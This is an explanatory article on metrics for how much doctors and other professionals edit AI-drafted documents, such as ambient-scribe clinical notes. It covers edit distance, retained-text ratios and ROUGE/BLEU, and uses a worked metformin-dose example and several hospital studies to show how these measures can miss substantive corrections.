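# Metrics for how much reviewers change AI-drafted documents

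## What can be compared when a professional reviews an AI draft

Metrics of reviewer change measure how far a professional alters a document that an AI system wrote first. Doctors, nurses, lawyers and police officers now routinely review such documents. A model produces an AI draft, which is the text before any person has changed it. A reviewer reads the draft, edits it where they think necessary, and signs, files or sends the final version. The simplest metric, edit distance, counts changed characters or words, and retained-text ratios measure how much of the draft remains. Organisations also count the drafts that staff use or send unedited, time the review from system logs, have people classify the edits by hand, or use software to check for changes in meaning.

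Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where the practice is already common. About 30 per cent of US doctors document visits with an AI scribe, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

### From source material to final version

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone records the sound in the room as digital data, and speech recognition converts the data into a transcript, often with a guess at who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the requested format, and the clinician reviews it. Each stage works only from the output of the stage before, so information lost at one stage is also missing from the later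 ones. If a patient points at a sore knee and nobody names the knee aloud, the transcript the model works from won't mention the knee.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. A doctor's question can appear in the note as the patient's statement. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, described a more serious error, in which a draft gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. Kuhn cites a study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes, and a simulated comparison of five products in which omissions made up roughly three quarters of all errors. Omissions are awkward for a reviewer, who has to notice what is missing.

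A hospital discharge summary condenses a patient's stay, and the model writes it from notes already in the patient's chart. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system of this kind built by Imperial College Healthcare in London. Without it, clinicians there search the record by hand, and about 80% of that record is free text.

For a reply to a patient, the source is the patient's message, sometimes with parts of the chart. Legal drafts are based on a case file, and police reports on an officer's recording or notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

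### What organisations keep

The final version of a clinical note stays in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep notes, orders and patient messages. The recording is usually deleted. According to the New York Times article, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days. UCSF Health tells its patients that it deletes recordings within 30 days. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives a limit of 90 days for audio and transcripts from its scribe.

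It is less clear what happens to the AI draft. Majid Afshar, a critical care doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the newspaper that no raw AI notes should stay on file long term, yet large archives of them exist. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) began with 98,311 note sections for which both the draft and the clinician's version had been kept. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed a corpus of 30,000 edited visits from several US institutions, held by the scribe company Abridge. Practice evidently varies by vendor and by hospital. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that no common standard governs how vendors handle audio, transcripts and notes. Legal and police work has its own rules for retaining drafts.

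An AI draft stored together with its final version makes a draft-final pair, and most of the metrics need nothing else. Their main limit is that a pair shows only what the reviewer changed. To learn whether the draft or the signed document is wrong, someone has to compare it with the source. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stored pairs for 200 notes but no audio. They could see a changed dose, but could not check which dose was correct or establish why the clinician had changed it.

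The problem is less severe for discharge summaries and message replies, because the chart notes and the original message are part of the record and an auditor can usually go back to them. An ambient scribe works from a recording, and the chance to check against it disappears within weeks. Misrai and colleagues accept the privacy case for deleting audio but note that immediate deletion rules out any later check of the transcript. They suggest keeping recordings until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period so that auditors can sample them.

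### Three reviewers and one wrong dose

Suppose that an ambient scribe drafts this line for a patient who takes metformin, a common diabetes drug:

"Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily and return in two weeks."

The doctor had said 850 mg. Three reviewers each receive the same draft.

| Reviewer | Final version | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue metformin 850 mg twice daily and return in two weeks. | Changed 500 to 850 |
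| B | Cont. metformin 500 mg BID, RTC 2 wks. | Rewrote the line in shorthand |
| C | Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily and return in two weeks. | Changed nothing |

Reviewer B's abbreviations are ordinary medical shorthand. "Cont." means continue, "BID" means twice a day, "RTC" means return to clinic, and "wks" means weeks. Anyone on the ward would read B's line and the draft as the same instruction. The dose is wrong in both, and only Reviewer A corrected it.

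A made a substantive correction, an edit that removes an error or a harmful omission from the draft. B made a stylistic edit, which changes wording, format or tone but not meaning. The 500 mg in B's and C's versions is a retained error, an error in the AI draft that remains in the final version. B changed far more text than A but left the patient's record no more accurate than C did.

The example is invented, but errors like it do occur. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care* reports an AI summary that attributed a rise in a patient's metformin dose to worsening diabetes. According to the simulated record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a more alarming case.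 She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

The word "harmful" matters in the definition of a substantive correction because many omissions are harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention. When six physicians wrote notes by hand for the six omission cases, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the draft, which suggests that the missing details weren't very important. The invention was more serious because the draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the claim, but the least experienced left it in. One error and six readers are weak evidence about the effect of experience,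 but the sixth note is one of the clearest examples of a retained error in the literature.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors that remain after review can spread to other records. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for an April 2026 workshop, Lee gives the example of a scribe that leaves out a symptom and a physician who misses the omission while signing the note in five seconds between patients. The omission carries over into the problem list and the registries, and the next AI summary treats it as confirmed history.

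### Edits that are hard to sort

Real edits are often harder to classify than A's and B's. For example, a clinician might change "due to" to "likely due to". Guo and colleagues, in their study of 200 notes, classed changes of certainty as language and style edits, while Jeong and colleagues classed them as clinical edits, alongside corrections of fact. The interviews at Irvine show why both choices are defensible. One clinician complained of saying "possibly" aloud and finding a definite diagnosis in the draft. Restoring the doubt there is plainly a substantive correction. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case it turned up later. That looks more like professional habit, although it also changes what the sentence claims. These edits come up often enough for their classification to affect a total. In 9,891 of the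 62,811 section pairs that the hedging study retained, the replaced text contained a hedge before or after the edit, though the hedge itself need not have changed.

Another difficulty is that reviewers sometimes add information the model never had. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit. This improves the note, but it does not correct a mistake the model could have avoided. Jeong and colleagues call an edit grounded if the information given to the model supports it, and ungrounded otherwise. An ungrounded edit can still be accurate, since it may draw on an examination finding that nobody spoke aloud, a conversation with a colleague, or the patient's older records, which most ambient scribes cannot read.

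Such edits appear to be common. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in the Abridge corpus contain at least one. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers read a random 20 of those and judged 80% to be true cases, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). Because the researcher checked only 20 notes, sampling error alone could put the share anywhere from about a third to about half. The estimate also leaves out any such edits in notes the model didn't flag.

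Comparing a draft with its final version doesn't show whether an inserted sentence is something the doctor said and the scribe dropped, or something the doctor never said. A dropped statement is a fault in the draft, but in the second case the clinician is adding information the scribe never received, sometimes for a reader outside the clinic. A neurosurgeon at Irvine, for example, described making sure the history showed a set number of weeks of physical therapy, because the insurer would not approve the operation without it. Of the 30 clinicians interviewed, 25 mentioned editing for coding, legal or evidential reasons, 26 for professionalism or easier reading, and 17 to protect the accuracy of the record. These answers make it hard to treat every edit as a corrected mistake, though they come from one institution using one product and don't give the share of edits made for each reason.

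### Who wants the numbers

Hospitals want to use changes in editing as a safety signal. UCSF runs a monitoring platform for clinical AI that covers, among other risks, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In workshop slides, Yazdany asks whether clinicians' editing of scribe notes is changing over time. If editing falls, the drafts may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading them closely, and a hospital needs to know which.

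*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians rated only 356 of the notes (4.7%) for errors and possible harm. The vendor also supplied the percentage of note content that physicians had edited, which is an appealing measure because collecting it takes none of their time.

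Researchers use the same data to study oversight, specifically whether human reviewers catch the model's errors. Developers can use it as training material, since each pair records what an expert preferred to the model's own text. Jeong and colleagues warn that ungrounded edits spoil this material, because training a model to reproduce facts it never received teaches it to make facts up.

All four groups often have to use the same edit rate, but the metformin line shows that their needs conflict. A hospital monitoring safety cares most about B and C, whose notes contain the wrong dose. A vendor that scores its product by the amount of editing would count C's untouched draft as a success and B's shorthand as the worst result of the three. A researcher would want to know whether C read the line and missed the error or never read it, which cannot be determined from the text. A developer would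 value A's edit, but B's would be useful only for a model that should write the way B does.

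## Counting changed characters and words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. When each edit changes a single character and counts as one, it is called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, the Soviet mathematician who introduced it in 1965 for work on error-correcting codes. Computing it takes no medical knowledge, and the same draft and final version always give the same number.

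### How the distance is computed

Trying every possible sequence of edits would take far too long. Wagner and Fischer published what became the standard method in 1974, and it builds the answer up from the beginnings of the two texts. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the final version. Producing j characters from nothing takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j. Removing i characters takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i. Every other value is the smallest of these candidates:

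- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a character of the draft
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a character of the final version
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, which pairs one character from each text, with c = 0 if they match and c = 1 if they differ

The table below shows the values for Reviewer A's change from 500 to 850, with the draft down the side and the final version along the top.

| | (nothing) | 8 | 5 | 0 |
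|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **0** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The cell where the two 5s meet holds 1, because matching them takes no edit and the only edit so far is inserting the 8 in front. The bottom right cell holds the answer, 2. Those two edits could be either replacing the 5 with an 8 and the first 0 with a 5, or inserting an 8 at the front and deleting a 0 from the end. The doctor may instead have retyped the whole number. Edit distance is the minimum number of edits, calculated afterwards from the two texts, so it can't show how the doctor made the change.

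How much each type of edit counts is a convention. Jurafsky's lecture slides at Stanford count a substitution as 2, as if the editor had deleted one character and inserted another. Under that rule, the distance from 500 to 850 is still 2, by inserting an 8 and deleting a 0, but the distance from 500 to 800 rises from 1 to 2. If a paper reports only an "edit distance", readers can't tell which rule it used.

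### Words and diffs

The same method can count words instead of characters. Correcting "hypotension" to "hypertension" counts as two character changes or one word change. Writing out "BP" as "blood pressure" counts as 14 character changes but only two word changes, so counting words gives less weight to spelled-out abbreviations. The number of word changes depends on what the software treats as a word. If it splits the text at spaces, removing the space in "500 mg" counts as one character change but two word changes, because one new word replaces two old ones. Software can store an accented letter, common in Spanish or Catalan notes, as one symbol or as two, so two texts that look identical on screen may have a character distance above zero.

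Programmers compare versions of a file with diff programs. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) describes the method many of them use. The draft's words run along the top of a grid and the final version's words run down the side. A step to the right deletes a word, and a step down inserts one. Where the two words match, a diagonal step keeps the word and doesn't count as an edit. The path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest deletions and insertions is the shortest edit script. The algorithm looks for a path with no edits, then one, then two, and stops when it finds one, so it is fast when the texts are nearly the same. It is still the default in Git, the version-control program most programmers use.

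Myers's method has no substitutions, so Reviewer A's one changed word counts as 2, a deletion and an insertion. The script has N + M − 2L steps, where N is the number of words in the draft, M is the number in the final version, and L is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order (gaps allowed). Reviewer B's shorthand has 8 words against the draft's 11 and shares only "metformin 500 mg" with it, so the count is 11 + 8 − 6 = 13. This exceeds the number of words in either text, and dividing it by the draft's length would give 118%.

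Guo and colleagues ran a word-level Myers diff over 314 pairs of note sections and found 1,804 changes: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. A replacement is a deletion and an insertion at the same spot, counted as one change. Each change can span one word or many. The list of changes helps people find edits to read, but the total is not comparable with a Levenshtein count of words.

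### Moved paragraphs

None of these methods has an operation for moving text. In *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves*, Tichy (1983) gives the example of "abcde" becoming "deabc". The longest sequence of characters the two strings share in order is "abc", so a diff deletes "de" from the end and inserts it at the front. This counts as four character edits, though an editor would call it one move.

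Moving text can add more to the distance than all the other edits to a clinical note combined. If a doctor moves a 60-word paragraph from the end of a 300-word note to the beginning, the distance is about 120 words, or 40% of the note, even though the wording hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues list reorganising or condensing content among the five main types of edit doctors made to AI drafts in their sample.

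Tichy addressed this by rebuilding the new text from the longest pieces that can be copied from the old one, so "deabc" takes two pieces. This made the stored differences only slightly smaller across 1,400 pairs of successive file versions. But nearly all of those files were computer programs, and notes may be different.

*Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) tests whether allowing for moves brings the number closer to an editor's effort. A language model answered 200 French accounting questions without reference material. Four accounting experts, who were given the right information, then each corrected all 200 answers, producing 800 timed edits. The new measure, based on file compression, counts how many additional phrases a compressor needs for the final version once it already has the draft, so a moved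 or copied block adds very little to the count.

Their measure correlated with editing time at 0.71, slightly higher than Levenshtein distance at 0.68. When Devatine and Abraham added the experts' reference text to the draft before comparing, to allow for copying and pasting, the figures became 0.81 and 0.59. Adding the text puts Levenshtein distance at a disadvantage, because it counts the deletion of all the reference material the expert didn't use. Translation Edit Rate, an older measure from machine translation that counts a shifted block of words as a single edit, correlated at only 0.42 without the reference text and 0.28 with it. So allowing for moves doesn't guarantee a better measure. Plain character counting is a fairly good guide to effort, though a correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation in editing time.

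### The metformin line, scored

The three reviewers show that effort and correction are different things. The draft has 62 characters and 11 words. Each percentage below is the number of changed characters or words divided by the length of the draft or the reviewed version, whichever is longer. For all three reviewers, that length is the same as the draft's.

| Reviewer | Characters changed | Words changed | Dose in the final version |
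|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrected the dose | 2 (3.2%) | 1 (9%) | Right |
| B, rewrote in shorthand | 33 (53%) | 8 (73%) | Wrong |
| C, changed nothing | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

B's eight changed words are five substitutions and three deletions. B changed far more than A or C in both characters and words, and A's counts are much closer to C's. A's one changed word would be less than 0.4% of a 280-word note, no more than someone might change by tidying a comma or two. A hospital that ranked these reviewers by edit distance would conclude that B was the most attentive.

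Jeong and colleagues call edit distances coarse proxies for clinically meaningful edits, and the example suggests why a better algorithm won't fix this. Correcting an error in a dose, a side of the body or a "no" changes only a few characters, while style edits can be spread over the whole text. Counts of changed characters will therefore mostly measure style edits, unless reviewers rarely rewrite for style or the draft is missing long passages.

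### What to divide by

Raw distance grows with the length of the document, so most studies divide it by something, usually the length of the draft, the length of the final version or the longer of the two. B's 8 word edits are 73% of the draft but 100% of the final text, which has only 8 words. The choice matters most when reviewers add or cut a lot. If a doctor adds 100 words to a 100-word draft, the change is 100% of the draft and 50% of the final version. If the doctor cuts a 200-word draft in half, the change is 50% of the draft and 100% of the final version.

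Reviewers sometimes make large additions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median AI draft had 168 words, and doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted a median of 0. If a doctor added 50 words to a 168-word draft and deleted none, the change would be 30% of the draft's length or 23% of the final version's. It is worth reporting additions and deletions separately, as that study did, because a single distance doesn't show whether a doctor filled gaps or trimmed padding.

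Dividing by the longer text always keeps the result between 0 and 100%, but the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015) points out that the percentages can break the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For example, changing "ab" to "aba" and then "aba" to "ba" changes one character in three each time, or 33%, but changing "ab" directly to "ba" changes two out of two, or 100%. When a note passes from the AI to a junior doctor and then to a senior one, the percentages for the two stages can therefore add up to less than the percentage for the overall change. The manual says such violations are infrequent when lengths vary little. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) proves that dividing instead by the number of steps in the comparison, including matches, gives a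 measure that always obeys the rule.

For most hospitals, the greater danger is comparing percentages that have different denominators or units. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of words, calculated with the vendor's own formula. That figure can't be compared with another hospital's percentage of changed characters.

### A controlled comparison at NYU Langone

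A study from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, clearly shows the effect of the denominator. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI text needs more editing than text by physicians. The documents were hospital courses, the part of a discharge summary that narrates the patient's stay. The researchers randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, all lasting four to eight days. For each admission, they had the hospital course written by the patient's own physicians, and they generated another with a tool inside the electronic health record that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

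Ten residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, edited the texts in random order without knowing which kind they had. They spent 10 minutes reading the patient's record and then had 3 minutes to improve each text. They worked towards a written standard that a hospital course should be complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation, meaning invented or erroneous content. Giving everyone the same target is a strength of the design, because in ordinary use doctors edit towards their own preferences.

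| Mean per hospital course | AI text | Physicians' text | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised distance | 31.5% | 44.8% | below .001 |
| Raw distance, in characters | 616.6 | 782.2 | .63 |
| Characters added | 196.9 | 358.9 | below .001 |
| Characters removed | 395.7 | 422.1 | .99 |

The normalised distance, the study's primary outcome, is the raw distance divided by the number of characters in the original or the edited text, whichever is longer. The AI text did clearly better on this measure, and a computed score for change of meaning also favoured it. The difference in raw distance was not statistically significant, so the significant result for total editing depends on dividing by length. Part of the contrast between the two P values probably comes from a correction for multiple tests, which the researchers applied only to the secondary outcomes. If the P value of .63 for raw distance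 includes that correction, the uncorrected value would be about .15, still well short of significance.

Small and colleagues divided by length because the AI texts were longer, averaging 281.9 words against 225.9, and they considered an unadjusted comparison unfair. This is reasonable because a longer text has more places for an error, and 600 changed characters are a smaller share of a long document than of a short one.

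Dividing the number of changed characters by the length of the draft favors wordy drafts, which is a particular problem when the standard asks for concision. The AI originals were about 25% longer, so if residents had changed the same number of characters in both kinds of text, the AI percentage would have been about a fifth lower. The 3-minute limit makes this more important, because residents could change only so much in that time, whichever text they had. The physicians' texts also varied far more in length, and a very short one that a resident has to expand will show a high percentage. The study supports the claim that residents changed a smaller share of the AI text, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the AI text took less work.

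The researchers also had the edited texts rated, which most studies don't do. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, compared the two edited versions of each hospital course, again without knowing which was which. Two physicians judged each pair, giving 200 evaluations on a scale from −10 (physicians' version much better) to 10 (AI version much better).

The edited AI versions scored 3.00 points higher on completeness and did not differ significantly on concision, cohesion or the total. They scored 0.98 points lower on freedom from invented content, a small but statistically significant difference. On this item, the attending saw no difference in 129 evaluations, rated the physicians' version better in 52, usually only slightly, and rated the AI version better in the remaining 19. So the AI drafts, of which residents had changed a smaller share, were also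 somewhat more likely to contain something untrue after editing.

Small and colleagues read the lower percentage as a sign that the AI drafts were of higher quality. The completeness ratings fit that reading, but the ratings for confabulation, which reviewers are supposed to catch, don't. Residents may have missed confabulations because they had so little time, and the researchers list the time limit and automation bias among the possible causes. Nobody assessed how harmful the errors were. The attendings attributed many of them to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, and the tool of the time worked from summaries of summaries, a step that newer models have made unnecessary. The ratings are also noisy, since two attendings gave the same pair identical scores on an item only 26% to 47% of the time. They are still better evidence about errors than the edit distances, because the attendings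 had read the patient's record.

### Edit distance as an accuracy score

Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, tested an AI scribe in public primary care centres in Catalonia, Spain, and used Levenshtein distance as a measure of the notes' accuracy. They divided the number of changed characters by 6 to get an approximate number of words, then divided by the length of the recording in minutes. Three quarters of the samples had fewer than 24 corrected words per minute of consultation, which the researchers classed as a low revision load. Only five samples exceeded 48, and 26% of the notes had a distance of zero. The researchers concluded that the initial transcription was of good quality.

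Dividing by minutes of audio makes the result depend on how long people talked, so the same correction to the same note scores half as much for a 20-minute consultation as for a 10-minute one. For a 10-minute visit, A's corrected dose comes to about 0.03 words per minute and B's shorthand to 0.55, both negligible on this scale.

The cut-off is also generous. At 24 words per minute, it allows 240 changed words in a 10-minute visit. The median AI draft in the emergency department study had 168 words, so a doctor could replace every word with a new one and still have a low revision load. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues say that they chose the categories for convenience and had not validated them. They also call the compared text the note in some places and the transcription in others. A full transcript is much longer than a note, so 24 words a minute would be a far smaller part of it.

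The word "accuracy" is a larger problem. The researchers could not calculate a word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, because they had no independent transcripts of the recordings. Using the clinician's edited version as the reference assumes that the clinician found every error and changed nothing else. Reviewer C missed errors, and Reviewer B also changed text that was not wrong.

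The clinicians' comments give some idea of what the edit distance missed. Of the errors they mentioned, 38.7% concerned context or meaning, 19.4% terminology or numbers, and 8.1% style or format. The researchers suspect that people report clinical mistakes more readily than matters of taste, so the true share of stylistic edits may well be higher. Correcting a wrong number adds little to a character count, yet terminology and numbers were the second most common category of error mentioned.

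Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a distance of zero "does not guarantee clinical correctness" and may reflect automation bias. Elsewhere, they describe the 26% of notes with a distance of zero as directly usable without manual rework. Checking a few dozen of these notes against their recordings of the consultations would have shown how many were right.

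## Measuring how much of the draft survives

One common formula for the retained-text ratio is almost the same as subtracting edit distance from 100%. Other formulas ignore text the reviewer added, or ignore word order. For one set of emergency department notes, switching between two of these formulas changes the result from 95% to about 62%.

### Dividing by the final version

In the pilot at UC Davis Health in California that *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes, the scribe's vendor used this formula:

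retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final version)

Word edits are additions, substitutions and deletions. The researchers don't name the vendor, but UC Davis Health's *AI scribe tool now available to all attending physicians* (2025) reports that a pilot group there began using the Abridge scribe in summer 2024.

Reviewer A made one edit to the metformin line and ended with 11 words, which gives 91% retained. Reviewer B made 8 edits and ended with 8 words, which gives 0%, although 3 of the draft's 11 words ("metformin 500 mg") remain. Heavy cutting can push the score below zero. A reviewer who cut the line to "Continue metformin" would have kept 2 words and deleted 9, for a score of 1 − 9/2 = −3.5, or −350%. The formula therefore measures the rate of editing, not the share of the draft retained. The largest change listed in the pilot is exactly 100%, so either the vendor sets negative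 scores to zero or no physician in the sample cut enough to score below zero.

Deletions lower the score more than additions do because they also shorten the final version. With a 100-word draft, deleting 20 words gives 75% and adding 20 gives 83%, so a doctor who trims padding appears to reject more of the draft than one who fills gaps. The pilot's researchers converted the scores into a percentage of "AI-generated words" changed, which is misleading because the figure includes words the doctors added.

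Machine translation researchers have used a similar measure for two decades. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) had people edit a machine's translation until it was fluent and had the right meaning, then divided the number of edits by the average length of existing reference translations. They did not divide by the length of the edited text because annotators could then have lowered the score by favouring long versions.

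Snover and colleagues also coached the annotators to make as few edits as possible. They found that without this instruction, the scores were much higher and no longer measured how many edits the translation needed. Other annotators then checked the edited sentences and changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips the first annotators had left in. Hospitals that apply an edit rate to routine notes usually don't tell reviewers to leave acceptable wording alone or have a second person check the edited notes.

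### Dividing by the draft

Kang and Zhang (2026), who work for Knowtex, a company that sells an AI scribe, present their measure in *KnowBench* as the counterpart of the translation score. It is the share of the draft's tokens (words or parts of words) that remain in the final version. Counted in words, Reviewer B retained 3 of 11, or 27%, and the reviewer who wrote "Continue metformin" retained 18%. The result can't be negative and is easy to interpret.

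Retention doesn't account for additions. If the draft leaves out a drug allergy and the doctor types it in, retention stays at 100%. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot reported omissions more often than any other error, and a draft with omissions still gets a perfect score if the doctor only adds what is missing.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, the scribe drafted 44,589 words and doctors deleted only 2,274, so about 95% of the draft survived. But doctors also added 18,140 words, and the final notes came to 54,140. The UC Davis formula, which also counts additions, would give 1 − (18,140 + 2,274) ÷ 54,140, or about 62%. (The study's totals don't quite add up. Using the final length that the additions and deletions imply gives 66%.) An automated comparison found that the transcripts already contained the information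 in 722 of the 872 additions. So most of the additions, which the 95% figure ignores, were information that the scribe had received but left out of the note.

Kang and Zhang report that clinicians retained 97.99% of the draft text across more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties. They pool the tokens from all visits, so long notes count for more than short ones, and they exclude edits to formatting. When those edits are included, the figure is at least 95.7%. The UC Davis median, which corresponds to 91% retained, is not comparable because it counts additions and gives every note equal weight.

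The researchers say that readers can't tell whether the retained 97.99% is clinical content or template text that no clinician intended to change. Some of it is also text carried forward from the previous visit's note. The researchers have a companion measure, the share of the final note that the system wrote, but have not published its results. Retention was highest in nephrology (98.9%) and general surgery (98.8%) and lowest in primary care and psychology (both 96.8%). They take the lower figures as a sign that the measure works, since corrections should concentrate where notes are least standardised. The same pattern would appear if template text inflated the other specialties' scores.

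Reporting both the share of the draft that was kept and the share of the final document that is new helps, because either number alone can give a poor idea of who wrote the document. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) gives both for a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents, which 13 climate scientists wrote using a Google model. Of the 131 sentences in the AI draft, 123 (93.9%) had a counterpart in the final report. But the final report had 288 sentences, and 58.3% of them had no counterpart in the draft.

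Even together, the two numbers are a poor measure of correction. Buck and colleagues counted a draft sentence as retained if the final report still expressed its theme. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the currents are weakening, and they lowered the stated confidence that human activity is responsible from medium to low. Buck and colleagues call these the two most consequential corrections, yet their rule can count both sentences as retained.

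### Editing and errors at UC Davis

The UC Davis pilot is unusually useful because the physicians also rated drafts for errors. All 31 physicians were volunteers, and 23 worked in family practice or internal medicine. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply retention data for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes, 935 of which came from those two specialties.

Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, as measured by the vendor's formula, and the middle half of the notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. They left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. This wide range suggests that the amount of editing depends on physicians' personal habits as well as the quality of the drafts.

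To rate errors, physicians checked drafts for four problems: information from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person, omissions, invented content, and bias. They scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it). The table gives an example of each level.

| Severity | Error in the AI draft |
|---|---|
| 0 | Included advice on substance abuse that the clinician had not given |
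| 1 | Recorded a spine clinic appointment as a referral still to be made |
| 2 | Reported electrocardiogram results as echocardiogram results |
| 3 | Stated wrongly that the patient was on methadone |
| 4 | Gave an improper medication dose in the plan |
| 5 | Stated wrongly that the patient should continue the current metformin dose |

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity and an echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan, but changing one to the other in a draft takes a one-word edit. Correcting the wrong dose or the wrong metformin instruction, which are both at the top of the scale, might take no more editing.

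Physicians rated 356 drafts and found omissions in 64 (18%), invented content in 41 (11.5%), misplaced or inaccurate information in 33 (9.3%) and bias in 4. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error of severity 4 or 5. These counts may well be too low, because each physician rated drafts of their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later, and could miss an error as easily when rating a draft as when signing a note. The severity scores were also individual judgments that no second physician checked.

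The researchers combined the ratings into a quality score out of 4, deducting 0.2 for each point of severity in each category. Of the 356 rated drafts, 68% scored a perfect 4, meaning the physician found no error above severity 0. Yet physicians edited 85% of the 960 notes with retention data. The two sets of notes are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that physicians often edited notes in which they would have reported nothing wrong.

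Otolaryngology, the ear, nose and throat specialty, is the most striking case:

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Median quality score (lowest) | Notes with edit data | Median share edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 182 | 4.0 (1.8) | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 4.0 (1.4) | 364 | 9.5% |
| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.8 (3.0) | 4 | 22.4% |
| Otolaryngology | 26 | 4.0 (4.0) | 21 | 34.4% |

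Otolaryngologists gave all 26 of their drafts a perfect score, but they changed a larger share of the text than physicians in any other specialty. Otolaryngology was therefore the scribe's worst specialty by retained text and its best by physician rating.

The samples are too small to be conclusive. Only three otolaryngologists took part, so one doctor with strong views on style could account for much of the 34.4%. Finding no errors in 26 drafts is also compatible with a true error rate of about one in ten. The pilot did not compare the two measures note by note, which would show whether physicians made the most edits to the drafts with serious errors. The researchers say they are now looking at how the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings. For now, the pilot gives a reason to doubt that retention tracks errors, but does not show that the two are unrelated.

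### Counting shared words

Researchers without a vendor's formula often borrow scores that computer scientists designed to test machine-written text. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced one for translation in 2002, and Lin, in *ROUGE*, followed with a set of scores for summaries in 2004. Both compare a machine's text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. The versions that count single words are ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1:

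- ROUGE-1 = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- BLEU-1 = shared words ÷ words in the machine's text

BLEU counts a repeated word at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" that consists of "the" seven times. The reference, "The cat is on the mat," contains "the" twice, so the score is 2/7. BLEU also lowers the score when the machine's text is shorter than the reference, since otherwise a fragment such as "of the" could score 100%. If the reference has r words and the machine's text has c, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c).

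The final version is the natural reference for a draft-final pair. ROUGE-1 is then the share of the final version's words that also appear in the draft, and BLEU-1 is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the final version. A researcher can just as easily use the draft as the reference, which swaps the two scores, apart from BLEU's length penalty. If a paper reports a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 without naming the reference, the score could mean that 80% of the draft's words survived or that 80% of the final version's words came from the draft.

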